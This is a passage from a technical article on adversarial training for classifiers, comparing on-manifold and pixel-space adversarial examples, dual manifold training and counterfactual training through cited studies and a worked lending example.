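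A search can also fail because λ is too small. With He and colleagues' formula and λ = 1, a search along the lender's true line from (0, 0) would stop at a distance of 0.35, with a score of −0.75, because the penalty on distance then outweighs any further gain. It would miss the counterfactual at 1.41, which it can reach only if λ is at least 4. He and colleagues kept λ at 1 in their main comparison. In a separate test on Adult, raising it from 0.5 to 1 increased the success rate from 52% to 67%. Repeating a failed search with a larger λ is a simple way to rule out this cause.

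On German credit, the direct attacks succeeded, so general robustness can't explain why the latent attacks rarely did. The cause must be the VAE, the search settings or a lack of realistic errors. PGD's in-distribution success rate of 70.4% against the neural network depends on the same poorly trained VAE, so it isn't reliable evidence that realistic errors were common. A better test of whether the latent attacks missed realistic errors would be to ask people who know credit applications to judge PGD's altered records.

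## Training on the generated examples

After a search finds inputs that a classifier gets wrong, a developer can train the classifier on them with their correct labels. Training on realistic examples corrects different faults than training on unrealistic ones, and realistic examples are not always better.

### The two training objectives

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. For each training input, an inner search finds the permitted change that most increases the loss. An outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered input. For training inputs xₙ with labels yₙ and weights w, this is a min-max problem:

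min over w:  Σₙ max over δ:  L(f(xₙ + δ; w), yₙ)
subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Stutz and colleagues moved the inner search into the latent space:

min over w:  Σₙ max over ζ:  L(f(dec(zₙ + ζ); w), yₙ)
subject to |ζᵢ| ≤ η for every i, with zₙ = enc(xₙ)

Training on ordinary adversarial examples should make the classifier robust to arbitrary small changes in its input, while training on examples that stay on the manifold should make it more accurate on real data, because errors on the manifold are generalisation errors.

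The lender's faulty classifier, which approves incomes above 0.8 instead of 1, needs both. Its score is x₁ − c + k(x₂ − x₁), with c = 0.8 and k = 5. A search along the line x₂ = x₁ from the refused applicant at (0.7, 0.7) finds a wrongly approved one at (0.9, 0.9). Training on that example raises c towards 1 but doesn't change k.

Suppose an ordinary search can change each income figure by up to 0.1. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), it finds (0.4, 0.6), which scores 0.6 and gets approved. Training on this example lowers k. With k = ½, no permitted change to that applicant's figures would raise the score above −0.2, so the lender would still refuse the loan.

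Both kinds of training can also teach the classifier wrong labels. An applicant at (0.95, 0.95) would not repay, but either search could move the record to (1.05, 1.05), where applicants do repay. The training objective keeps the old label, so it penalises the classifier for approving an applicant who would repay.

### When on-manifold training improves accuracy

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. On FONTS, where they knew the manifold exactly, on-manifold training reduced the test error considerably, especially when there were few training images. The benefit remained when they replaced the known manifold with their VAE-GANs. It was smaller but still clear on handwritten characters, and diminished further on Fashion-MNIST and the celebrity photographs, where the generated images were less realistic.

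On Fashion-MNIST, training with transformations known to preserve the label recovered the gain without a generative model. The inner search chose six numbers, within limits, that shift, shear, scale and rotate the training picture. This worked better than applying the same kinds of transformation at random. Random changes to the latent codes were not effective either, so the benefit came from searching for difficult examples and not merely from more varied ones.

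The labels also mattered. When a single generative model for all the classes produced the examples, many of the examples had changed class, and training on them gave a slightly higher test error than standard training.

Ordinary adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the network having to learn seemingly random noise patterns in addition to its task. On FONTS, adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of standard training. Supplying extra data has since become the main use of generative models in this field. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) follows a leading method that trains CIFAR-10 classifiers with 1 million to 50 million images from a diffusion model, compared with 50,000 in the original training set. The diffusion model supplies the starting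 images, and the inner search for adversarial examples then changes their pixels freely.

### Training against both searches

To study natural images with an exactly known manifold, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, trained StyleGAN, a GAN that produces detailed pictures, on part of ImageNet. They then replaced each of 76,680 photographs with the most similar picture StyleGAN could make, so every image in the new dataset lies on StyleGAN's manifold.

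Their method, dual manifold adversarial training, sums the two objectives. At each step, it trains on one version of the image with altered pixels and another with an altered latent code. Xiao and colleagues tested the same combination on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and under each kind of attack.

| Images | Training | Unaltered | Pixel search | Latent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
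| StyleGAN versions of ImageNet | standard | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| | ordinary adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| | on-manifold | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| | both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| | ordinary adversarial | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| | on-manifold | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| | both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

On both datasets, combining the two kinds of training kept most of the protection each gives alone. It also did so in Xiao and colleagues' results on MNIST, where the combination reached 95.7% under the pixel search and 96.0% under the latent search. Their ImageNet figures match those of Lin and colleagues in all but one entry, so they are not an independent replication.

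On-manifold training raised accuracy on unaltered images by 3.4 percentage points on the StyleGAN images but lowered it by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10. The most likely reason is that the generator matched the StyleGAN test data better. Lin and colleagues' test images were StyleGAN outputs, whereas CIFAR-10 consists of real photographs, which a generator reproduces imperfectly. Some of Xiao and colleagues' training examples may also have been unrealistic or had the wrong label, because their latent search did not limit how much the picture could change.

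The strength of the search also matters. With one latent search step instead of five, Lin and colleagues got higher accuracy on unaltered images (80.8%) but less protection against latent attacks (20.2%).

Dual training also helped against attacks that were not used in training. Lin and colleagues tried seven, including artificial fog, artificial snow and image compression distortions, each adjusted to fool the network. Average accuracy was 40.9% with dual training and 34.3% with ordinary adversarial training. The gain was largest for fog (31.8% against 19.8%) and almost absent for a striped noise pattern (51.6% against 50.4%). Part of the improvement may come from the additional training, since dual training used two adversarial versions of each image instead of one.

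They then tested the networks on the original photographs. Dual training reached 74.7%, ordinary adversarial training 71.1% and standard training 67.2%. This is weaker evidence of a practical benefit than it seems, because all three networks were trained on StyleGAN's versions of the photographs. A developer would normally train on the photographs themselves, so a network trained that way would be a more useful comparison.

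### A case where the generator is the manifold

On-manifold training should work best when the generator defines one of the classes. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) used it on detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors often recognise images from the generator they were trained on but miss those from others. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the detectors relied on traces of the random noise a diffusion model starts from.

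They held the diffusion model and its text prompt fixed, and adjusted only the starting noise until the detector classified the image as real. This succeeded for all 1,000 prompts, often within about ten steps. They collected 6,000 such images, labelled them as generated and trained the detectors on them. This improved the detectors' ability to recognise images from generators not used in their training, including newer ones with a different architecture.

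This task avoids two of the usual difficulties. Every output of the diffusion model is a generated image, so the search can't change its true label, and there is no gap between the estimated manifold and the model's real output. But the objective does not penalise unusual starting noise, so some of the images may still be ones that the model would almost never produce in normal use.

*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) applies the constraint as a penalty, using datasets whose largest class has up to 100 times as many images as the smallest. The search for adversarial examples changes pixels within the usual limit, but incurs a penalty when the network's internal features move away from those that a small generator produces for the class. Combined with a term that spreads the classes evenly apart, this improved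 robustness on three image datasets without reducing accuracy on unaltered images.

The penalty probably does not measure distance from a manifold. According to the published formula, each generator learns by minimising the squared distance between its output for a random code and the features of a random image from the class. The best solution is to ignore the code and always return the average features of the class. If Xian and colleagues trained the generators exactly this way, the penalty would mostly keep examples close to the centre of their class.

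### Whether the examples need to be realistic

Realistic adversarial examples can be slow to generate. An attack that edits a working malware file and checks that it still runs takes about 45 seconds per example, whereas changing the file's numerical features directly takes about 0.002 seconds. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) therefore tested whether training on quickly generated, unrealistic examples protects against realistic attacks.

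They studied three tasks:

- In text classification, the realistic attack replaces words with synonyms, and the unrealistic one misspells them. For example, "poorly executed comedy" becomes "faintly executed comedy" or "pKorly executed comedy".
- In the detection of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the realistic attack changes traffic records while keeping related figures consistent, such as the numbers of packets and bytes. The unrealistic one is PGD, which ignores these rules.
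- In malware detection, the realistic attack edits the program file, and PGD changes the numerical features that describe it.

The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack.

| Task | No adversarial examples | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
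| Botnet (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet (Virut) | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For botnets, training on unrealistic examples gave complete protection and harmed ordinary performance less than training on realistic ones. On Virut, the usual measure of how well the detector ranks botnet traffic above normal traffic fell from 80.0% to 78.8% with unrealistic examples and to 71.9% with realistic ones. Unrealistic examples helped a little for text and hardly at all for malware, and generating four times as many didn't improve either result.

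The comparison is biased towards realistic training, because the last column uses the same attack for training and testing. For text, however, realistic training also did better against a second synonym attack that the classifiers had not trained on. On film reviews, accuracy under that attack rose from 12.2% to 19.6% after training on misspellings and to 27.5% after training on synonyms.

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely the unrealistic changes resemble the realistic ones in direction, size and the features they affect. For botnets, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. The malware attacks were much less alike, since the realistic one always changed 266 features, mostly related to the functions a program imports, while PGD made tiny changes to nearly every feature. In the text task, the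 changes were similar in direction and size, but the misspelled sentences clustered in a few places and left much of the decision boundary uncovered.

Their evidence about the direction of the changes is weaker than their evidence about which features change. In the malware task, three unrealistic attacks had exactly the same average similarity to the realistic one (0.39), with the same spread, although they changed different features. That would happen if the calculation compared the altered files instead of the changes, because the unrealistic attacks barely changed the files. The tasks also used different training procedures, and PGD's malware examples came from a neural network although the detector was a random forest.

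The same principle applies to the lender's data. With the threshold at 1 and k = 5, training on the unrealistic applicant at (−0.10, 0.12) lowers k. If k falls to ½, the classifier also refuses the ordinary applicant at (0.85, 0.90), whose score drops from 0.10 to −0.125. Training on the unrealistic applicant corrects an error on a realistic one because the same steep slope caused both errors. It would not correct a threshold of 0.8, which causes errors on the line itself.

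In the malware task, another attack produced examples that obeyed every feature rule Dyrmishi and colleagues had written down, but training on them did not help either. Accuracy was 75.8%, slightly below the starting point. The attack had changed only a few features whose rules were easy to satisfy.

### Counterfactuals in the training loss

*Counterfactual Training* uses unrealistic examples in a different way, to teach a classifier which inputs do not belong to a class. During training, it repeatedly takes some real inputs x, picks a new class y⁺ for each at random, and searches for a counterfactual x′. It also draws a real example x⁺ of the new class. The loss is

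L(f(x), y) + λ₁ [E(x⁺, y⁺) − E(x′, y⁺)] + λ₂ L(f(x̃), y) + λ₃ [E(x⁺, y⁺)² + E(x′, y⁺)²]

where E is the energy computed from the classifier's logits. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The λ₁ term lowers the energy of the real example and raises that of the counterfactual, so the classifier learns to treat the real one as more typical of the class. Once counterfactuals resemble real examples, the two effects cancel.

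The λ₂ term uses an intermediate input from the search for the counterfactual x′. The search passes through inputs only slightly different from x, and the method saves as x̃ the most altered input in which no feature has changed by more than a set limit. The λ₂ term trains the classifier to keep giving x̃ the original label. This supplies adversarial examples with almost no extra computation. The λ₃ term keeps the energies from growing without limit.

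The experiments compared this method with standard training of the same small network. The next table shows the results on real data. The counterfactual tests used ECCCo, which searches for low-energy inputs. The plausibility columns give the reduction in two measures of implausibility: the average distance from the counterfactuals to real examples of the target class, and a statistical difference between the two sets as a whole. The last two columns show how often the search reached the intended decision.

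| Data | Reduction in distance | Reduction in set difference | Valid, standard | Valid, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 0.2% | 34% | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | 11% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10% | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 100% | 94% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | inconclusive | 100% | 100% |

The gains on Adult and the credit card data are hard to interpret because the plausibility measures cover only valid counterfactuals. More than a quarter of the searches on these datasets failed after counterfactual training, and those searches may be the ones that would have produced the least plausible results. The California housing results are clearer evidence because every search succeeded under both kinds of training.

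The networks also became much more robust to small changes, and accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same on most datasets. Leaving out either the λ₁ or the λ₂ term reduced this robustness, and most of the improvement in plausibility came from the λ₁ term. Training takes longer, but using the method for only the second half also brought improvements.

A user can also protect features that a person can't change, such as age. The method then ignores any implausibility in those features, which pushes the classifier to rely on other features. With the protected features held fixed, valid counterfactuals were 18% closer to the original on average across nine datasets. The results ranged from 66% closer on Give Me Some Credit to 35% further away on handwritten digits.

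During training, the search for counterfactuals can use any gradient-based method. ECCCo generally gave the best results, while the VAE-based REVISE gave smaller gains and sometimes reduced plausibility. The paper's explanation is that REVISE's counterfactuals depend largely on the VAE, so they contain little information about the classifier's own faults.

For example, ECCCo's search on the lender's classifier can reach the absurd applicant at (−2, 2.5), whose score is 19.5. Raising the energy there means lowering that score, and reducing k lowers it fastest. REVISE searches only along the line and returns (1, 1), where k has no effect on the score. Comparing (1, 1) with a real applicant at (1.5, 1.5) therefore gives training no information about the classifier's steepest slope.

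### A training procedure

A developer who needs both accuracy and robustness can combine the methods as follows:

1. Set aside real test data, and train a standard classifier for comparison.
2. Choose a source of on-manifold examples. Known transformations are safer than a generative model that reproduces the data badly. If a generative model is necessary, use one per class or one that takes the class as an input.
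3. Run the latent search on a few hundred inputs and have people label the results without seeing the intended labels. If many have changed class, reduce the limit η and repeat.
4. Train on a mixture of clean, on-manifold and ordinary adversarial examples, making new ones as the classifier changes.
5. Test accuracy on the real data, then under a pixel search and a latent search.

A reasonable starting mixture is half clean examples, as Stutz and colleagues used, with the rest split equally between the two kinds of adversarial example. The best proportions depend on the purpose. Stutz and colleagues found that adding on-manifold examples to ordinary adversarial training improved accuracy but reduced robustness. In Lin and colleagues' work, robustness to the pixel search fell by one percentage point.

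People can't check every example because training generates new ones continually, but they can estimate the rate of wrong labels from a sample. If 10 of 200 sampled examples have the wrong label, the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. Repeating the check late in training is useful because the search has to move further as the classifier improves, which makes it more likely to cross into another class.

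The latent test should use a different generative model from the one used in training. Lin and colleagues used the same StyleGAN for both, so their results don't show whether the protection extends to realistic changes that StyleGAN can't make. If a realistic attack exists for the task, the developer should test against that too. In the malware task, testing with feature changes alone would have missed the attack that mattered, which was editing working malware files.
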